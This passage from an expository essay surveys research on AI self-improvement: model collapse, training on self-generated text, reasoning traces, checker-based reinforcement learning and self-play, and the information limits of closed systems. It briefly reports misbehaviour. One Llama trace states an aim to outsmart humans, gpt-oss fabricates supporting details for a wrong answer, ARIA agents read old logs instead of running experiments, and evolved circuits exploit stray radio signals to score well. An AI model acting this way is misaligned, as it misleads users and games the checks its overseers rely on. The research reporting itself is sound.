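They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Each later model trained on a dataset of the same size, generated by the model before it. When none of the original data was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data was included in each round,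 performance fell only slightly.

Even the models without original data did much better than the untrained starting point of 115, so they had not lost everything. The decline was probably faster because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling at random and so tends to leave out rare ones.

### Keeping the original data

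Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that new text on the internet usually adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained a series of small language models, each from scratch, on short children's stories. In one version, stories by the latest model replaced the previous dataset, and in the other they were added to it.

The first GPT-2 model had a loss of 1.82 on held-out stories (lower is better). With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 in the fourth round and 2.91 in the tenth. With accumulation, it fell to 1.74 by the fourth round. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because replacing the originals with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still gave a loss of 2.18 in the fourth round.

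Sampling temperature also mattered. A temperature below 1 makes a model pick likely words more often, and one above 1 makes it pick them less often. At a temperature of 0.3, a model that gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% picks the first 79% of the time. If the next model learns this perfectly and also writes at 0.3, it picks the first word 99% of the time, however large the sample. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, replacement at this temperature raised the loss to 9.85 by the tenth round.

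They also proved a result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n times the first round's. If the data accumulate, the new noise in round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the pooled data, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/i². The total error is then the first round's error times

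1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < π²/6

or at most about 1.64 times the first round's, however many rounds follow. Replacing the originals with ever larger synthetic datasets gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

In practice, a model that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse despite accumulation, and its pictures no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

In a closed system, stored data count as part of the starting information, so keeping them adds no new information. They let each round recover what the previous model failed to learn or pass on. The data need not be written by humans, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories. The improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 is also compatible with the law. Later models had larger datasets and so trained for more steps, and they may have learnt more from the same originals.

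### Gains from unprompted text

Some models improve after training on their own text, even without the original data, a question, a teacher or a checker. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave base language models (pretrained but not trained further) only the marker that opens a text and let them write whatever followed. They then trained each model on about five million tokens of its own output, going through the same text 40 times with very small adjustments to the weights.

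Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, improved at answering science questions and choosing sensible endings to passages, and kept these gains. With text sampled at a temperature of 1.25, its score on school mathematics jumped early in training, then fell back towards the starting level. Its programming improved modestly. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection did not produce the gains in mathematics and programming.

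Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B gained much less from the same procedure. It improved a little on multiple-choice comprehension, but ordinary text often helped as much or more. It did not improve at mathematics and got considerably worse at programming.

These gains do not conflict with the closed-loop inequality, because a benchmark score measures how well a model uses its information. In an extreme case, a model that gets every yes-or-no question wrong could reach 100% without any new facts if training taught it to reverse its answers. Alemohammad and colleagues propose that pretraining gives a model abilities it does not fully use, and that training on its own text can bring them out. In the terms used for cryptographic keys, the usable information rises although the total does not.

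A test on the Pythia models, whose training data are public, supports this explanation. Alemohammad and colleagues gave the models the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from those data. Before the self-training, Pythia-6.9B continued about 540 of the passages word for word. Afterwards it continued only about 34 that way, and it gave the true continuations a lower probability. Yet its score on science questions rose by about 2.5 points. It seems to have become worse at reciting its training data and better at using what it had learnt from them, although some of the lost passages may still be in the weights in a form that this test cannot detect. The smaller Pythia-1B improved at first under the same settings and then got worse.

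*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), which gives its own argument that a closed loop cannot add information, relates such findings to the idea that self-improvement is sharpening, in which a model moves towards outputs to which it already assigns high probability. Sharpening cannot fully explain the Qwen results, because text sampled at temperature 1.25, which contains more unlikely words, sometimes helped more than text sampled at 0.75. Alemohammad and colleagues also found two sets of text, one written by Qwen and one by LLaMA, to which Qwen assigned almost the same average likelihood. Training on Qwen's own text improved its reasoning, while training on LLaMA's text had no benefit or did harm.

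Alemohammad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text by larger models. Its own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series, and then text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently. The larger models almost certainly had information that the small one lacked, so I(X;S|Z) was probably greater for their text, even though it helped less. The researchers hypothesize that a model learns best from text that is compatible with what it already represents, but they did not measure this directly.

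The gain in mathematics is temporary, so keeping it requires stopping the training at the right time, and finding that time requires a test with known answers. Using the test to choose the best of 40 passes through the text supplies at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics, but it may determine whether the final model is better or worse than the first.

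### Getting more out of a fixed corpus

A model trained once on a collection of documents does not learn everything they contain. For example, a model that reads "A is B" often cannot answer when asked what B is. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of the missed information by having a model write new documents based on the old ones.

Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. They then searched the same text for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method, and trained the model to write the second document when given the first. The model wrote 75 billion tokens of new documents. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on a mixture of the original and synthetic text.

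To separate the effect of the synthetic text from that of more training, they compared three models that each trained on 200 billion tokens in total. The first saw the original text 20 times and averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. The second, which had the synthetic documents, scored 2.3 points higher than the first. The third, which had 200 billion tokens of real text without repeats, scored 5.5 points higher than the first. The synthetic text gave 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text.

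In a larger experiment, with 50 billion original tokens and a trillion tokens of training, the share was 48%. The comparison model there had only about ten times as much real text, because Yang and colleagues ran out of documents. The gains were also smaller, at 0.8 points compared with 1.7.

In this experiment, the starting information includes the original text and the first model's weights. If D is that text, the data-processing inequality limits the final model's information about X to I(X;D), and a model that has read D 20 times can still be well below this limit. Yang and colleagues think their method helps because a model has to identify what two documents have in common to produce one from the other. Ordinary training treats each document separately and misses such connections. They attribute the gain to a weakness of the transformer, the type of network they used, and suggest that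 a better design might learn the connections without synthetic text.

One of the paper's examples also shows a limit of the method. The original document is a guide to San Diego coffee houses, whose author complains that Café Lestat has good beans but doesn't know how to make excellent espresso. One of the synthetic versions calls Café Lestat a stand-out and its baristas amazing. The model had no other evidence about the coffee, so it invented the praise. In the smaller experiment, an automatic check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents and 1.8% of the real ones. In the larger experiment, it found them in 8.7% of the synthetic documents.

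The experiments were also not completely closed. Yang and colleagues found related documents with a separate model, Qwen3-0.6B-Embedding, which had been trained on other data. It wrote none of the text, but its choice of pairs could have brought some outside information into the training. They expect that the main model's own internal representations could do this job, since it only requires sorting pairs into related and unrelated, but they left that test for later. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) accurately describes the method as improvement without distillation from a ready-made, instruction-tuned model, but this does not rule out help from an embedding model.

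### Imitation as a way to improve

Zenil and colleagues conclude from the copying result that imitating one's own output "is not itself an improvement operator". Perfect imitation leaves the model unchanged, and if the imitation is imperfect, there is no reason to expect the resulting change to be good. An "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would require a way to tell which changes are improvements, and writing more text does not provide one.

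Alemohammad and colleagues' results show that training a model on its own text can still improve it. The copying result assumes unlimited text sampled at a temperature of 1, but much of their training used text sampled at 1.25, so the model that best imitates that text differs from the one that generated it. The same procedure helped Qwen with programming and harmed LLaMA, and the two cases could be distinguished only by an outside test. This supports Zenil and colleagues' narrower claim that a recursive process needs some criterion of success.

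A model can still converge to the true distribution if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose that in each round the new distribution mixes a share α of the true distribution with the current model's. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, so it tends to zero. If α is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Whether the error disappears depends on the sum of the shares over all rounds, rather than the share in any one round. If the model is trained on finite samples, the sample size must also grow fast enough for the correction to outweigh the sampling noise.

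Zenil and colleagues also do not require the outside information to be human text. A failed experiment or a sensor reading can correct a model, while a large collection of human text may add little if the model has already learned its contents. They do not regard self-play in chess as closed, because the rules determine who won, whatever the player predicts. The accounting used for AlphaZero includes the rules in the starting information, so the whole system can be closed. Under both descriptions, self-play works because the player's predictions do not determine the result.

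They accept both the data-processing inequality and Levin's law, and deny that a preference for short programs can get around either. But they point out that these laws do not help anyone choose a method. Two systems with the same data have the same upper limit on what they can learn, but one may find a useful pattern that the other would not find in the time available.

The condition in their subtitle, that self-improvement is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", is therefore less restrictive than it sounds. They use this term for building and testing explicit models, such as programs or equations, and they include neural networks that do this. They no longer consider the frontier systems Fable and Astra purely statistical language models, and rate them as better, though still limited, candidates for this work.

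The problem is harder, in their view, when a system must also improve its own standards of evaluation. A chess program never needs to revise what counts as a win, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure and which experiments would separate the competing explanations. A system that bases these decisions only on its current beliefs may become more consistent without becoming more accurate, much as Li and colleagues' judge became stricter while the responses stayed the same.

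## Reasoning traces and self-play with a checker

Many language models write out their working at length in a reasoning trace before they answer a question. A program computes the trace from the prompt, the model's weights and some random bits. By Levin's inequalities, the trace therefore has no more information about the world than the prompt and weights together, up to a constant, unless the random bits add some by an unlikely chance.

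Longer thinking should help a model multiply two 20-digit numbers. The prompt determines the answer, and a model that cannot produce it in one go may get there by writing out partial products. Longer thinking should not help the model find the birthday of a stranger who appears nowhere in the training data, because the model lacks log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information, and writing more does not supply them.

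Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a Shannon version of this limit. Let c be the prompt, A the correct answer, W the weights, T the trace and R the model's final response. Then

I(A;R|c) ≤ I(A;T|c) ≤ I(A;W|c)

They treat an obscure fact as a random draw from m equally likely answers, independent of all other facts. An inequality due to Robert Fano then gives

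P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A;W|c) + 1) / log m

If the weights contain no information about a birthday, the model must get it wrong at least 88% of the time, however long its reasoning trace is. The bound is loose because there are so few possible answers, and a blind guess is in fact wrong 99.7% of the time.

### Mathematics and trivia

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested three open models with and without a reasoning trace. To switch thinking off, they forced each model to leave its thinking section empty. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), queries that people typed into Google (Natural Questions) and competition math problems (MATH), and could not look anything up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without thinking and then with it.

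| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B fits the prediction well. Thinking removed 74% of its errors on MATH, 27% on TriviaQA and 8% on Natural Questions. For Olmo, it removed 50%, 23% and 6%, although Olmo gained almost as many percentage points on TriviaQA as on MATH. The smallest model gained almost nothing on any benchmark. It scored 65.5% on MATH with an empty trace, which suggests that it may have worked through the problems in its answers instead.

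These comparisons are between some thinking and none, whereas Zhao, Hooi and Ng varied the amount of thinking. They tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions and told most of the models to answer only when sure. Accuracy barely changed in most cases. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much without getting noticeably more answers right. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on one set when their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, but the lower limit had often cut them off before they finished.

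Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it thought longer, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it did so by declining to answer.

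With a search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% on questions that depend on hard-to-find documents, and halved its wrong answers. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong answers by over 10 points. The documents were an external signal, and thinking helped the model find and use them.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng attribute the flat accuracy without search to a lack of information in the weights. Their experiments don't rule out another explanation, that the weights contain the facts but longer traces fail to retrieve them.

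### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did try to separate them, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the original passage up to where the fact appears, could usually supply it without thinking. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may name the venue of Oasis's first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

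By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with thinking they still missed 11–12%. Thinking let models designed for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not directly know, but only 5–20% of those they did not seem to have stored. Levin's law allows a few recoveries of facts that seemed not to be stored, because a model may infer a fact from others, guess correctly, or have stored it in a way the test missed. The test could also count a fact as stored when it wasn't, since the passage may help a model guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that the passage did not give away.

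Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. GPT-5 did 9 points worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and thinking reduced the gap to 2 points. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple-choice, so the models could recognize answers that they could not produce.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. The filler contains no facts, so the extra computation must have helped by itself. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and on SimpleQA more than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

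The content of a real trace helps too. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model gave a wrong name, but with thinking on, its trace listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off again and gave the model the facts from the trace, minus the answer, and it still got the name right. Filler of the same length did not work. In these cases the model recalls related facts from its weights and uses them to recall the answer.

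The facts in a trace can be wrong. On SimpleQA, traces whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. They also estimated that keeping only traces that mentioned facts, which in principle needs no outside information, would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%. Keeping only traces with correct facts would raise it to 31.3%, but they checked the facts with a web search, so the further gain relied on outside information.

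### Two kinds of checker

A trace lasts for one answer, but training can build the results of many traces into the weights. In reinforcement learning with a checker, a model samples several answers to a question, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if the learner considers both outcomes equally likely. If one answer in 100 passes, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. But a long training run may use millions of verdicts, and the total information they can carry depends on where they come from.

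A code executor or a proof checker is a fixed program, V. Anyone who has V and the model's starting state s, including its random bits, can compute every verdict in the run. By the earlier limit on what any added string can tell a system about a target, the whole run adds at most

K(V|s*) ≤ K(V) + c

bits. If a proof checker takes up 10 kilobytes, it can add about 80,000 bits at most, even if it returns a billion verdicts. Those bits are mainly about its own rules, and a model that has read the checker's manual already has many of them.

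A model can still learn something about people from an executor. In Python, rounding 2.5 to a whole number gives 2 because the language's designers chose to round halves to the nearest even number, a choice that mathematics does not determine. Once the model has learnt how Python behaves, there are no more such facts to learn, and the executor's remaining use is to shorten the search for correct answers. The model could work through each program itself, slowly and with mistakes, but the executor lets training discard a wrong attempt at once, which raises the usable information.

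Each call to an answer key, a laboratory test or a human rater may supply a fact that the model could not have computed, such as whether a compound dissolves or whether a reader found a reply rude. Whether a checker brings in new facts depends on the questions as well as the device. An answer key is a fixed file, so it too adds at most its own length. A key to 100,000 unrelated trivia questions is long because its answers don't follow from anything shorter, but a key to 100,000 multiplications adds almost nothing because the questions determine the answers.

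Li and colleagues require an external signal to contain information that the model lacks, whether the signal comes from a verifier, an environment or a rubric. This requirement suits measurements and human judgements, but it suits a proof checker poorly if the target is mathematical truth. Mathematical truth has no alternatives, so its Shannon mutual information with anything is zero. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out improvement that does happen. One could represent the model's uncertainty by assigning probabilities to unproved statements, but then the model's own calculations would also count as new information, and the limit on closed loops would no longer hold.

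Separating the two kinds of checker avoids this problem. An executor can help a system improve at programming for a very long time while adding almost no information about who won an election. Li and colleagues' bound for each round is correct, but it does not show that a fixed program has a total limit across all rounds.

This account explains why a model can learn so much from such a small signal. A verdict of "correct" applies equally to every acceptable answer, so it constrains far more of the model's behaviour than a single reference answer would, and what the model learns is less tied to one style or subject.

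Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, rank checkers by reliability, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. If checkers were ranked instead by how many new facts about the world they supply, a proof checker would be near the bottom, even though it never accepts a false proof. A human rater who is wrong one time in ten still supplies about half a bit per verdict on an evenly balanced question, and can keep doing so with new questions.

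Even training with an answer key may mostly help a model use information it already has. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, rewarding answers that matched the key. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, whose facts are more obscure, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. The traces hardly changed in length, and the model often just reached the right answer sooner. Since the test questions were new, most of the gain probably came from better recall. Verdicts also teach missing facts slowly, as with the agent that had to try 1,024 signals one by one.

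### Self-play with a code executor

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on programming tasks that it wrote for itself. The model proposes a program and an input, and a Python executor runs the program on that input to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The executor checks the answer.

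The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, so it learns to set tasks that are hard but possible. The process began with one program that returned its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues rejected any program that gave different outputs on two runs, which kept the executor close to a fixed checker.

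A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized for code improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. On mathematics, which was not part of its self-play training, it rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. In a test with the general version of the model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

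The "zero" in the title refers to the tasks in this last stage. The base model had already learnt from a huge amount of human text and code, and the gain depended on the model. The average rose by 5.7 points for the code model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2. If the executor counts as part of the starting state, as the rules did for AlphaZero, the system was closed, and training made information it already contained easier to use.

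The Llama model also wrote in one trace that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The executor tests only whether an answer is right, so its verdicts contained no information about whether people would want a system with that aim.

### Self-play with a library

R-Zero, a later method from 2025, has a model write its own questions and, with no executor, treats the model's most common answer to each as correct. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-Zero's gains reversed after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of those answers fell from 79% to 63%. A majority vote among a model's samples is computed from the model's own state, so it cannot correct an error that most of the samples share.

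SPICE gives the model documents instead. In one role, the model reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. In the other role, it answers the question without seeing the passage. Early in training, the model used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien moon that exactly covers its star, which required comparing angular sizes.

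Liu and colleagues ran all three methods on the same base models and averaged the scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

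In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, SPICE reached 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. The choice of documents also affected what the model learnt. With mathematical web pages alone, it averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4% on mathematics and 37.0% on general reasoning.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to outside knowledge. The documents can bring in new facts, which an executor cannot do for long. But they may also have helped by suggesting more varied practice questions, and the tests measured reasoning, not recall of the 20,000 documents. In each of 640 rounds, the model trained on eight answers to one question for each of 128 documents, so the 655,360 verdicts carried only 82 kilobytes of information at most. Anything else it learnt from the documents must have come through the wording of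 the questions and through training to write them.

SPICE gives the question-writer the highest reward when half the answers are correct, which is also when a verdict carries a full bit of information. On Qwen3-4B, this rule averaged 44.9%, compared with 40.7% for Absolute Zero's reward rule. But the advantage may not carry over to other methods. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) added a similar rule to Absolute Zero, and accuracy fell by 2%.

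### New abilities or easier sampling

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use the ones it has. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of base models and their reinforcement-learning-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

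Suppose a base model solves one problem in half its attempts and another in 1% of them. Training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves both problems almost every time and averages 96%, while the trained model still solves only the first and averages 50%.

Yue and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning and concluded that the base models could already sample the paths the trained models took. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did introduce new patterns of reasoning.

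Chae and colleagues ran the same test on Absolute Zero, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play again helped at small k. The base models were ahead at large k, but this time the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that the variety of self-made tasks helps preserve what the base model could do. They also argue that self-play can never produce a solution that has zero probability under the base model.

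That argument is correct but rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every string some probability, however small. In practice, training can reward only what the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies to Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. Suppose a solution needs two steps, each of which the model takes once in 10,000 attempts. It will find the whole solution about once in 100 million attempts, too rarely for training to reward it. If easier problems first teach it to take each step one time in ten, it will find the whole solution about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

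Pass@k at large k is also an awkward measure of ability. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Even when the reasoning is sound, picking the correct sample out of k takes up to log k bits of information or a checker. Without either, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is of little use.

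Gekhman and colleagues also used pass@k, but to compare the same trained model with thinking switched on and off. On factual questions, the advantage of thinking persisted up to k = 100 and often grew, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled pass@k. Traces can therefore recover stored facts that direct answers rarely produce, even in many attempts. Because the model had the same training in both conditions, the comparison does not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

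Levin's law does not settle the dispute either. Neither the base model nor the trained one lacks information about the answer to a mathematics problem, so the law permits both outcomes. AlphaZero's reinforcement learning reached a level of play that no feasible number of samples from the initial network would have matched. The law does predict which kinds of training can supply a fact that is missing from the weights. Distillation from a model that has the fact can supply it, and so can training with an answer key, but training with a code executor cannot.

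## How much an isolated program can infer about the world

A model that trains in isolation with a code executor may still be able to name the winner of an election, because its earlier training data included news. A closed system can start with anything from a few lines of code to information retained from a large library. Real machines are also harder to isolate than the definition suggests.

### What a program starts with

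A string of L bits has at most about L bits of information about anything. Universal search, which runs all programs in turn, might fit into 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits. A machine that holds nothing else starts with at most about 4,000 bits of information about the world, and most of those specify how to run programs.

Even short programs contain traces of the people who wrote them. A commenter on *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, a puzzle in which readers try to find the program behind a mysterious file, points out several. Computers usually group bits in eights, although some older machines used 36-bit words. Image files store three numbers per pixel because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, and compressed files leave out details that people can't see or hear. A program with an ordinary image decoder therefore contains some information about human eyes, though it might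 be unable to infer what the number three refers to.

A trained model starts with far more information than the search program. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on text written up to 1913. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 30 million times as much space as that program. A byte of text, roughly one letter, takes eight bits to store without a model. With this model's predictions, it takes 1.235 bits if the text dates from before the cutoff and 1.604 if it is later. Most of what the model learned about language still applied after 1913. The gap between the two figures reflects new facts, but probably also changes in style and subject.

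It is hard to know exactly what text such a model was trained on. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Nick Levine and colleagues tried to train a model only on text from before 1930. Historical documents are often misdated, and the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Stored knowledge can also look like inference. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with neutral labels, where chance would give 50%. With neutral labels, relativity was the only case it always got right, because the theory contains a formula that is recognizable even when its symbols are renamed. Someone who saw only the 87% result might conclude that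 the model could judge theories on their merits.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment, first presented in 1996, to produce a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits, and no clock or other timing component.

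An evolutionary algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the output. Strings with better scores had more offspring, with some mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

Only 32 cells contributed to the circuit's behavior. Some of them affected the output although no path led from them to it, and fixing one of these at a constant value severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit began to make errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C or the evening air cooled it to 23.5 °C. The same 1,800-bit configuration scored about 7% lower in a different region of the same chip.

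The strings started as random bits, with no information about the chip. But every test score measured that particular chip, so selecting on the scores put information about its physical quirks into the strings. A simulation with ideal logic gates could not have supplied that information. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* relates Thompson's finding to a security technique that identifies individual chips by small manufacturing differences. A program that can measure those differences can learn something about its own chip that its code doesn't contain.

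Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe Layzell's attempt to evolve a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors. Since random circuits almost never oscillate, the scoring also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond sampling period to be mistaken for oscillation. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna. In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because they were using it as a path to ground. Some of the true oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on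 a nearby bench.

Nobody had built a radio receiver into these circuits or programmed the algorithm with any information about radio. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the same result, because its programmer must decide in advance which outside influences can affect the circuit.

These circuits got around their isolation through many physical trials, each scored by an outside computer, and not by reasoning. A program on an ordinary processor has fewer ways to detect its surroundings, because digital circuits round voltages to 0 or 1, which removes small differences. But it can time its own operations, and their speed may depend on the chip's temperature or on other programs sharing the machine.

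Software often provides an easier route to outside information. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the agency's experiments in which AI agents had to discover the laws of invented worlds. In early runs, some agents found old logs and tried to read about previous attempts instead of relying on new experiments. Levin's theorem applies to closed systems, but someone has to examine the machine to find out whether it is closed.

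### When noise contains information

Outside noise does not help a machine learn about a target unless the noise is related to the target. Like any external signal, noise N can give a machine in state Z at most I(X;N|Z) additional bits of information about a target X. This bound is zero if N is independent of X and Z together, as private coin flips are. The radio signals were different because they depended on what the nearby computers were doing.

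A machine can infer a fact about the world from readings that depend only very weakly on that fact, if it can take enough of them. Suppose a voltage reads high 51% of the time when a soldering iron is on and 49% of the time when it is off. If both states are equally likely beforehand, one reading provides only about 0.0003 bits about the iron's state. But if the readings err independently, the majority of 10,000 readings is right about 98% of the time.

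Physically random noise can be informative too. Thermal noise in a resistor gets stronger as the resistor warms, so a machine can estimate the resistor's temperature by measuring the strength of the noise, even though nobody can predict any single reading. A source of private random bits has to remove this effect so that its output has the same distribution at any temperature.

### How many observations a law needs

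Suppose the target is one of 2^k equally likely hypotheses and the machine receives n bits. It could receive 2^n different messages. If it names one hypothesis for each, it can name at most 2^n of the 2^k possibilities, so its chance of being right is at most

2^(n−k)

Finding the answer for certain therefore takes at least k bits, and k are enough if each one rules out half of the remaining hypotheses.

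A few well-chosen observations could identify a simple law. Fewer than 2^4000 laws have programs shorter than 500 bytes, so 4,000 well-chosen yes-or-no observations could single out any one of them. By comparison, an uncompressed webcam image with a million pixels has 24 million bits.

Real hypotheses are not equally likely, and Solomonoff's theory of prediction, known as Solomonoff induction, handles this by favouring simple ones. Each computable hypothesis h assigns a probability h(x) to the data x, and the theory gives h the weight 2^−K(h). The combined prediction is

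M(x) = Σ 2^−K(h) · h(x)

The sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms for the true law h gives

log 1/M(x) ≤ log 1/h(x) + K(h)

The left side is the number of bits an ideal reasoner needs to encode the data, and log 1/h(x) is the number needed by someone who knew the law from the start. The reasoner needs at most K(h) more bits in total, however much data arrives. If the law takes 4,000 bits to describe, the reasoner's predictions must soon become nearly as good as those of someone who knows it.

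But this guarantee covers only predictions of further data from the same source. If two laws give the same predictions for everything a camera can record, a reasoner can predict every frame and still have the wrong law.

### Three frames of a falling apple

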